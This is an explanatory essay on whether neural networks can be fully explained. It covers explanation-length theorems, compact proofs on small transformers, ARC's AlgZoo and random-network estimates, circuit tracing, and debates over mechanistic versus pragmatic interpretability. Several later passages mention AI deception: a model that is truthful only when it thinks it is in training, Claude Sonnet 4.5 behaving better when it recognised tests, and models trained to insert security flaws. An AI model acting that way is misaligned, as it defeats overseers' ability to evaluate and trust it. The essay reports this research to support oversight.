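Some hard problems become easy after small random changes to their numbers. This is usually true of the artificial problems that slow down the simplex method, which helps explain why the method is fast in practice. Wurm describes a result by Soltanalian that rules out the same explanation for exact verification of neural networks. Even with random noise on every weight, no exact method is fast on average unless fast randomised methods exist for every problem in NP. Training may still produce regularities that random noise doesn't.

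Adolfi and colleagues' theorem about methods that are wrong on only a small number of networks implies that many networks are hard to explain. None of these theorems is specifically about trained networks, which are a tiny share of all possible networks and could still be mostly easy to explain.

Cryptography suggests that people can deliberately make even a short program infeasible to analyse.

### How long must an explanation be?

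Even after somebody finds an explanation, it may be too long to use. In 2019 Yampolskiy argued that advanced AI systems will make some decisions that nobody can explain with complete accuracy in a way people can understand. If a decision depends on an enormous number of factors, an explanation has to leave some out to be comprehensible, which makes it less accurate. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how long an accurate explanation must be.

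Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, makes a similar idea exact with Kolmogorov complexity. Let f be the function that a model computes, and let g be an explanation, which Rao treats as a simpler function that predicts the model's outputs. K(f) and K(g) are the lengths of the shortest programs that compute them. Rao's complexity gap theorem says that if g is simpler than f by more than a small margin, the two must differ on at least one input. The proof is short:

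1. Suppose that g gives the same output as f for every input.
2. The shortest program for g then also computes f.
3. So K(f) is at most K(g), and g isn't simpler than f after all.

The theorem is true, but an error on one input may not matter much. Suppose a pocket calculator correctly adds numbers of up to eight digits, except for 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, for which it displays 0. Any exact description has to identify those pairs, which almost certainly takes about 45,000 bits. The description "it adds" is far shorter and is wrong about one pair in ten trillion. If nobody enters those pairs, the description is never wrong in practice. Rao claims that a simpler explanation must have an average error above zero, but the average can be zero if the inputs it gets wrong never occur.

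But the exceptions may be what people most need to know about. An explanation that is right on nearly every input would be a poor guide to a model that does something dangerous on the rest.

Rao concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible error all at once. The calculator example shows how much this conclusion depends on how error is measured. The explanation "it adds" has negligible average error but is completely wrong for the 1,000 exceptional pairs.

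Rao's proof shows that, for almost every function with random yes-or-no answers, an explanation shorter than about 18% of the full table of answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims the same for explanations only slightly shorter than the table, but that is too strong. A program could store three quarters of the table and use the more common answer for the rest, so it would be wrong on at most an eighth of the inputs. A trained network, however, isn't a random function, since its file is vastly shorter than its table of responses.

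### An inequality between accuracy and length

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, relate the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. They count an explanation as completely faithful only if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to the right answer y for the question x, and let L be the length of the explanation in bits. K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. Their inequality says that

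log<sub>2</sub>(1/Q(y|x)) + L ≥ K(y|x) − small terms.

The small terms are a constant and about twice the logarithm of L. The same inequality holds on average over all questions and answers, where the average of log<sub>2</sub>(1/Q) is the model's log-perplexity, which is low if the model is good. So if the right answers are complex and the model is good, a completely faithful explanation can't be short.

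The reason is that probabilities help compress data. If a model gives an answer a probability of 1/8, someone who can calculate the model's probabilities can identify that answer with about three more bits. Together, the explanation and those bits form a program that prints the answer, and no such program can be shorter than K(y|x).

The length of explanation that the inequality requires depends on K(y|x), which can't be much more than the length of the answer, because a program can always contain the answer and print it. An answer of 500 words is about 24,000 bits. Even if the model were certain of every word, the inequality would not require an explanation longer than the answer, which is a page or two of text. For a yes-or-no question, it requires almost no explanation.

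Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single question. This requirement raises the minimum length only to the complexity of the most complex answer. The file for Mistral's Large 4 is over 400 million times as long as the 500-word answer.

Treating a long list of questions as one question gives a stronger result. Suppose a model almost certainly knows the answers to a million unrelated factual questions, and each answer contains 20 bits of information that nobody could work out from the questions or the other answers. A completely faithful explanation of the model then needs about 20 million bits, or roughly 400,000 words. A person could read that in about 29 hours at 238 words a minute, the average reading speed that Suzuki and Wang cite. But hardly anyone could remember it, since the record for memorising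 digits of π, 70,000, corresponds to only 233,000 bits.

This supports Lillicrap and Kording's view that no short description can be complete for a system that stores many odd facts about the world, though most of a complete description would be a list of those facts.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of an AI system that matter for a particular use, and that governments and companies should assume explanations of AI are always incomplete. This is sensible advice for large models, but the inequality for single answers is too weak to establish it.

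### Is the valuable part the part that nobody can explain?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a stronger claim about large language models. The argument uses expert systems, the rule-based programs that engineers wrote in the 1980s after interviewing specialists:

1. Suppose that people can fully explain a language model.
2. They then have a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
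3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore can't describe everything the model does, which is a contradiction.

Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities are the ones that rules can't capture.

The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. In line 3 it means any set of readable rules, but the evidence for line 4 concerns the systems that engineers managed to write. Those systems may have failed because specialists couldn't put everything they knew into words, as Cheng says. Researchers studying a language model don't have to rely on its explanations. They can inspect every parameter and repeat every calculation, so they might find rules that no specialist could have told them.

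A complete set of rules exists if the rules can be any length, because the model's own code and parameters are such a set and perform exactly as well as the model. Cheng's conclusion that no complete set exists is plausible if the rules must be short enough for a person to use, but the history of expert systems doesn't prove it.

Even if no complete set of short rules explains a network, the unexplained part may not be the valuable part. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess learned some patterns that were new to them and useful. A network that had memorised a million coin tosses would have no short explanation and no value.

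Cheng also argues that a larger AI can't solve the problem by explaining a smaller one, because somebody would then have to explain the larger one. But people don't need to understand where an explanation came from if they can check it, as they can with the machine-checked busy beaver proof. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are valuable, especially for finding dangerous blind spots.

### Length and understanding

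Rao defines an interpretable function as one with a short enough program. By that definition the six-state machine Antihydra is interpretable, though nobody knows whether it halts. Timed Contrary is too, though people can't work out most of its answers for long texts. Suzuki and Wang assume only that an explanation must be short to be interpretable, so some short explanations may not be. They answer the objection that people can understand a long but repetitive text by pointing out that such a text has a short equivalent.

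A telephone directory with random numbers doesn't fit that reply. It has no short equivalent, but people can easily use it because they need only one entry at a time.

The length of an explanation also depends on what the reader already knows. A doctor may need only the word "pneumonia" where someone else needs a page. In Suzuki and Wang's theorem, the reader is a fixed program that interprets explanations. If that program contained a copy of Large 4, the words "Large 4" would be a completely faithful explanation. The theorem would still be true, because it includes a normally small term that depends on the program and would now be enormous.

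The theorems about length also apply only to explanations of everything a system does. Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations to future work. An explanation of a single property can be short and exact. For example, a program that stores a million random digits and prints whichever one the user asks for has no short complete description, but the fact that it stores only digits fully explains why it never prints a letter.

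## 2024 to 2026: attempts to understand networks completely

The theorems on explanation don't settle how well people can explain the networks that engineers train. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by working out which calculations inside trained networks produce their behaviour. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) distinguishes two aims. Some researchers want to recover the whole algorithm that a network has learned, in a simplified form that people can follow. Others look only for the circuit behind one behaviour.

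Either kind of explanation can seem convincing and still be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two teams that each published an apparently valid explanation of how a network performs the same task, although the two explanations contradict each other.

One way to test an explanation is to measure how much computation it saves. People who understand rule 90, for example, can find the colour of a distant cell without running the rule. An explanation of a neural network should likewise let people answer questions about the network with less work than running it on every input, and one that doesn't may only be a description that sounds right.

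### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied this test to 151 small, single-layer transformers that they had trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The training runs started from different random values, but all the networks learned much the same method. On average, they were right for 99.92% of inputs.

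There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can test them all. This takes about 2<sup>47</sup> (140 trillion) operations and proves exactly how accurate a network is, without showing how it works. Each extra number in the list would multiply the number of possible inputs by 64, and the researchers chose a length of four because it was the longest they could feasibly check this way.

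A transformer gives each position in its input a share of its attention. The shares add up to 100% and determine how much each position contributes to the output. These networks find the largest number in two steps:

1. They give larger numbers more attention. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention, relative to the others, by about 3.4.
2. They copy the numbers to the output in proportion to their attention, and the number with the highest score wins.

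Given 41, 40, 12 and 5, a typical network puts about 77% of its attention on 41, 23% on 40 and almost none on the rest. Even if the other three numbers are all 40, the 41 gets about 53%. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one input in 7,000.

A proof can use this structure to avoid checking most of the inputs. The attention step takes a weighted average, and the researchers proved that a network can't be wrong about an input with four different numbers unless it is also wrong about a simpler one. For the input 5, 20, 41, 12, the simpler inputs contain the largest number (41), the last number (12) and at most one of the other two. A computer therefore needs to check only combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 64<sup>3</sup>, or 262,144.

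The researchers also wrote 100 shorter proofs, which avoid even these combinations by considering different parts of the network separately. The table gives the average results for three methods:

| Method | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.92% | 2<sup>30</sup> |
| Test only the simpler inputs | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% | 2<sup>14</sup> |
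| Consider the parts separately | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% | 2<sup>13</sup> |

The last column gives an estimate of how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour completely if the explanation is right. Without an explanation, they would need all 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The explanation behind the second method reduces this to about 16,000 and makes the proof four million times shorter.

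But the shorter proofs guarantee a lower accuracy, even though the networks are just as accurate, because a proof has to count an input as an error unless it shows that the network gets that input right.

### Why small errors add up

Considering a network's parts separately loses information about how they work together. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 63. Their contributions always add up to 0. Somebody who considers the parts separately has to allow for the first adding 0 while the second subtracts 63, although this can never happen.

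Gross and colleagues knew from their explanation which parts varied together, so they moved most of the shared variation into one part before looking for the worst case. Without this step, the guarantee fell from 70% to 35%.

This doesn't work for errors that have no known pattern. The attention scores come from multiplying four tables of parameters, and one pattern in the result, the size of the number, is about 600 times as strong as the next. The researchers tried to save more computation by keeping only the main pattern in each of the four tables. They then had to assume in the proof that the omitted parts would combine in the most damaging way possible. The resulting error limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless.

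For example, if 100 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum is usually around 10 in size, but in the worst case it is 100. This gap widens in a network with many layers, because a proof has to allow for the errors growing at each layer, even if they mostly cancel in practice.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why the errors in a network don't build up. They suggest that researchers could replace guarantees about the worst case with estimates of what typically happens, though the estimates could be wrong.

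The experiment is good evidence that understanding can shorten a proof, but the networks lacked many components of a language model. The researchers also say the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insight. They had already found the explanation by ordinary methods.

Later proofs covered harder tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) mentions work on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock, and on more general operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling a pack of cards. The two contradictory explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention concern these more general operations. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues tried to turn both explanations into proofs and got no useful guarantee from either. With a new explanation that combined ideas from both, they guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks, in about 30% of the time needed to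 test every input. The time saved was much smaller than for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, but the result shows that proofs can help researchers choose between explanations.

The method is hard to apply to larger models mainly because people have had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* proposes basing the proofs on a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe activity across all of the first network's layers with one shared list of features. This could automate part of the work, but the proof would still have to account for any error in the crosscoder's description.

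### Estimates and surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, looks for estimates instead of guarantees. ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure rather than from a sample of test runs.

Calculus gives a mechanistic estimate of the average output of a single unit that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the unit's inputs are drawn at random from the standard bell curve, which is centred on 0, the average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.3989. Estimating it by running the unit on 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006.

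Mechanistic estimates can also be poor. If a network has to choose one of ten positions, its accuracy can be estimated at 10% from the structure of the task, but this ignores everything the network has learned. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judges an estimate in two ways. The simpler one is to check whether it is closer to the truth than random sampling gets with the same amount of computation. *Competing with sampling* explains why ARC made beating random sampling its main goal in 2025. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it has suitable hints about the network.

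The other way is surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log<sub>2</sub>(1/p). If a coin lands heads 20 times in a row, the surprise is 20 bits for somebody who thinks the coin is fair. Suppose they then turn it over and find heads on both sides. If one coin in a thousand is like this, the discovery has a surprise of about 10 bits, but the 20 heads are no longer surprising, so the explanation reduces the total from 20 bits to about 10.

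To judge an explanation of a neural network, ARC adds the surprise of everything people had to check in the explanation to the surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. It considers the network fully understood if the total is no greater than the bits of optimisation that went into choosing the network. Training that in effect picked one network out of a million would have used about 20 bits. An explanation that needs many more bits than that relies on coincidences that training didn't have to produce, which suggests that people have missed something.

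### Ten parameters

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. In *AlgZoo*, ARC describes its attempts to explain three networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of the three has ten parameters and reads only two numbers, x and then y, so it has to find the position of the smaller one.

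It has two units, A and B. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version in which every parameter is 1 or −1, and this is easier to follow:

1. After the network reads x, unit A holds x if x is positive, and unit B holds −x if x is negative. Otherwise they hold 0.
2. After it reads y, unit A holds y − x if that is positive, and unit B holds x − y if that is positive. Otherwise they hold 0.
3. The first position scores A − B and the second scores B − A. The network chooses the position with the higher score.

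If x is 3 and y is 5, unit A ends at 2 and unit B at 0. The first position scores 2 and the second −2, so the network correctly chooses the first.

The hand-built version is always right unless the numbers are equal. Up to a change of scale that makes no difference to the output, the trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative parameters, but most of them have different sizes. Let D be the second position's score minus the first's. D should be positive when x is larger and negative when y is larger. In the trained network,

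D = ax − by,

where a and b are positive numbers that depend on which units are active. There are six cases. In four of them only one unit is active at the end, and knowing which of a and b is larger is enough to prove that D has the right sign.

In the other two cases both units are active, and x and y may be almost equal. D then has the right sign for every input only if a and b are exactly equal. They differ by about one part in 2,048 (2<sup>11</sup>), so the network can be wrong only when x and y are within about 0.05% of each other.

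ARC could work out the error rate from this. If we draw each input as a point, with x across and y up, the correct answer changes at the line y = x. The network's answer changes at the line y = (a/b)x, which is tilted by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The wrong answers lie in two thin wedges between these lines, one on each side of the centre. Because x and y both come from the standard bell curve, all directions from the centre are equally likely. The error rate is therefore the angle of the two wedges divided by the full circle:

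(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the measured rate. ARC got it with a handful of calculations, whereas random sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as closely.

The surprise comes from four sets of checks:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Whether each of the ten parameters is positive or negative | 10 |
| Whether each of the four parameters between the units is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
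| Which of a and b is larger in each of the four easy cases | 4 |
| That a and b agree to one part in 2<sup>11</sup> in each of the other two cases | 22 |

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains about the accuracy. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, since training probably had to make a and b nearly equal. Nobody has measured that amount, so calling this "full understanding" is partly a judgement, though it is hard to think what else anyone would want to know about this network.

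### Where the explanations stopped

Checking every case worked because there were only six. The number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a list of checks would soon contain more bits than the parameters do.

ARC's next network has four units and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers noticed that some parts of the network nearly mirror others, so they could treat many cases together. Their estimate of its accuracy is about as good as random sampling with the same amount of computation. They think they understand this network more or less fully, but they are less sure than with the first. They also built an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

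The third network has 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers with 16 units and is right 95.3% of the time. The Alignment Research Center found that two of the units, 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, unit 2 takes the old sum of the two units, and unit 4 records by how much the new number exceeds that sum, if it does:

| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
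| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Three more units use this information. Unit 7 calculates how far the latest number falls short of the largest so far. Units 6 and 1 do the same, but each ignores one recent number. Ignoring a number helps find the second-largest. In the list 3, 9, 7, the largest number is still 9 if we ignore the 3 or the 7, but if we ignore the 9, it drops to 7, the second-largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a 22-unit network that calculates the largest number with each of the ten positions left out in turn. It is right 99% of the time, more often than the trained network.

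ARC's researchers could not get much further with the trained network. Most of the other 11 units have many strong connections, so nobody could study them a few at a time. They also couldn't match most of the trained units to units in the hand-built version. And the descriptions of the five units are only approximate, with errors that matter more for the more complicated units. This resembles the problem that limited the compact proofs.

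ARC therefore has no good mechanistic estimate of this network's accuracy. Random sampling, by contrast, typically measures it to within about 0.2 percentage points by running the network on 10,000 random lists. This takes about 30 million multiplications, which a laptop can do almost instantly. ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that is as accurate with the same amount of computation, and says it would consider this a major breakthrough.

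Two readers soon reported progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found a formula that accurately describes the activity of four units. It uses the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. But he had not looked at most of the other units and only partly understood how the parameters produce the formula.

The other reader, Martin Keane, replaced every number except the two largest with zero and found that the network then always gave the right answer, so its mistakes must come from interference by the other eight numbers. He also found that disabling almost any unit greatly reduces the accuracy, and that the network seems to represent the answer differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. He called his own description lengthy and said it involved some hand-waving. Another commenter asked him to deduce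 the patterns from the parameters and use them to estimate the accuracy. Keane replied with code that does part of this, but he wasn't sure it was what ARC wanted.

### Random networks are easier

ARC has since had more success with networks that nobody has trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, consider plain layered networks with random parameters and estimate their average output over random inputs. Their method never runs the network on an input. It starts with a statistical description of all the inputs together and calculates how each layer changes it:

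1. The description begins with the average of each input and how much the inputs vary, separately and together.
2. When a layer multiplies numbers by weights and adds them, the method updates these statistics exactly.
3. When the units replace negative totals with zero, the method uses an approximation. For more accuracy, it can track further statistics that describe how far the results depart from a bell curve.
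4. After the last layer, it reads off the average output.

For a network with n units in each layer, random sampling needs time proportional to n<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> to reach a typical error of ε. For small enough errors, the best version of the new method needs time proportional to n/ε<sup>2</sup>. The proof covers wide networks that have a fixed number of layers and units with a polynomial rule. The experiments used the ordinary rule, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. In them, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling to reach the same accuracy.

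The new method's advantage is greatest for rare events. Testing a network on 10,000 random inputs will probably miss an output that occurs once in a million. With a similar amount of computation, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities this small with an error of less than 30%. This would help engineers estimate how often a model does something dangerous, but only if the method worked on their model.

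The method doesn't yet work for trained networks. Training creates the patterns that make a network useful, and a few simple statistics miss them. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The remaining task, which ARC expects to be much harder, is to update the estimate after each small step of training.

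### A quarter of the prompts

Researchers who study large language models have mostly tried to explain one output at a time. In March 2025, two teams at Anthropic, led by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, published a method called circuit tracing. They trained a replacement for parts of a model. The replacement represents the model's activity as features, many of which people can label. The teams then traced which features influenced one another on a particular prompt.

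In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they thought they had found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In tests on a smaller model, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. Anthropic added that a person needed a few hours to understand the trace of a prompt with only tens of words.

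The one-quarter figure depends on which prompts the researchers chose and what they counted as a satisfying explanation. It doesn't measure what share of the model's behaviour people understand, or show that more researchers could explain the rest. Circuit tracing also starts from a given output, so it is a poor way to find behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

### The case against complete explanations

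Two months later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that researchers should expect the attempt to fail. The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could condense such a model's behaviour into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If someone could, engineers could presumably have built a far simpler model.

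People can still compress a model by describing its main patterns, but Hendrycks and Hiscott object that this leaves out the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of a model's complexity serves to handle these cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

They also point to the field's record. In 2023 researchers at DeepMind spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The circuit explained the model's behaviour less well when the researchers slightly changed the format of the questions. In 2025, after disappointing results, Google DeepMind gave less priority to sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity with a small number of active features. On one task, spotting harmful intent in users' messages, the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline.

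Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study AI from the top down. They recommend looking for patterns across many units that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthening or weakening those patterns.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about length is strongest against an explanation of everything a model does, and the theorems about length partly support it. But ARC's largest case study shows that length isn't the only problem. ARC still can't explain the model's 432 parameters, even though anybody can read them in a few minutes. At four bytes each, they take up about 1.7 kilobytes, which is already close to the size that Hendrycks and Hiscott think people could handle.

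An explanation can also leave out edge cases and still show how much it might be missing. The compact proofs do this by counting every input they can't settle as a possible error. This weakens the guarantee, as the fall from 99.92% to 70% shows.

### The case for trying anyway

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned to lead it in 2026, defends the search for complete explanations in *Returning to ARC*. He can measure how many simple mathematics problems GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves, but he can't predict that number from the network's parameters. He thinks this inability is at the root of the danger from advanced AI, because people who don't know why a model behaves well can't tell which new circumstances would make it stop. For example, a model might tell the truth only when it believes it is in training.

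One of his two bets, which he considers very likely to be right, is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. Mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising pattern they have studied closely, and he expects a model with trillions of parameters to be larger than these cases but not different in kind.

His idea of an explanation is weaker than a proof, but it has to predict the result approximately from how the computation works. The coin-tossing model of Antihydra may qualify, since it explains why the score keeps rising, even though nobody can prove that the machine never halts. The history of science is less convincing evidence than it seems, though, because people tend to study patterns they have some hope of explaining.

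Christiano is also betting that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the pattern it explains. Mathematicians find and explain patterns by hand. Engineers now find far more complicated behaviour by training networks automatically, so perhaps a computer could find the explanations automatically too. He thinks this is less likely than not, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI can do the researchers' work.

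These attempts might succeed without producing an explanation short enough for people to use themselves. The Alignment Research Center describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". A computer might find an explanation with as many parts as the model itself and use it to estimate how often the model will do something harmful. People could then answer important questions about all of the model's inputs.

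### The pragmatic position

In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a third approach, which they called pragmatic interpretability. They had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now start with a specific problem in AI safety, try the simplest method that might solve it, and measure progress on a task with a clear result. Unlike Hendrycks and Hiscott, they still look at a model's inner workings when that helps.

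One of their examples comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognised that it was being tested, which might have been why it behaved well. Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed patterns of activity connected with this recognition, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. They learned from this, without needing to know how the rest of the model worked, that the original results had been too favourable.

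This approach lets researchers find out quickly whether a method works. A simple measurement may be enough to catch a particular kind of deception, as with the models that Anthropic trained to insert security flaws. But researchers can choose a useful task only if they already suspect the problem. Success on known problems doesn't rule out others, whereas a complete explanation would cover problems that nobody had thought of.

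The approaches conflict less than they appear to, because a partial explanation can be useful long before it is complete. ARC says that even partial success in estimating rare events could have practical benefits. The disagreement is mostly about how researchers should spend their time. For models that companies are about to release, the evidence so far favours the pragmatic side, because no published method comes close to explaining such a model completely.

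### From 432 parameters to a trillion

Mistral's Large 4 has more than two billion times as many parameters as the network that ARC failed to explain completely. That failure is some evidence that Large 4 can't be completely explained either, but it is not conclusive.

Only a few people have worked on the small network, and they set themselves a strict standard: to explain all 16 units precisely enough to predict the network's accuracy without testing it. They haven't met that standard, though they know what several of the units do and can build a better network by hand. Researchers can understand a network well enough for many purposes without meeting this standard.

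The difficulty of understanding a network may also not grow in proportion to its size. ARC's method for random networks works better as the layers get wider, because the irregularities of single units average out. A small trained network has few units, so training may give each one several functions, while a larger network might keep those functions in separate units. Nobody knows whether these effects help enough to make up for the extra parts.

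On the other hand, the 432-parameter network stores none of Lillicrap and Kording's odd facts about the world, yet training still produced a solution that people can't fully follow. Its task can be stated in one sentence, its inputs are random numbers, and its whole file fits on a page. A language model does store such facts, and it probably also contains many mechanisms at least as tangled as this network's.

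ARC argues that people practically have to understand these small networks before they can completely understand language models, because language models can easily do the same tasks. A language model might do them in a simpler way, so people might not need to explain this network first. But a general method for explaining networks of any size should work on one with 16 units, and so far none has.

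Some facts about the network can still be proved. Its units only multiply, add and replace negative totals with zero, with no added constants, so doubling all ten numbers in a list doubles every unit's value and every score. The highest score stays the highest, and the network chooses the same position. This proof covers infinitely many inputs and doesn't require knowing what any of the 16 units is for.
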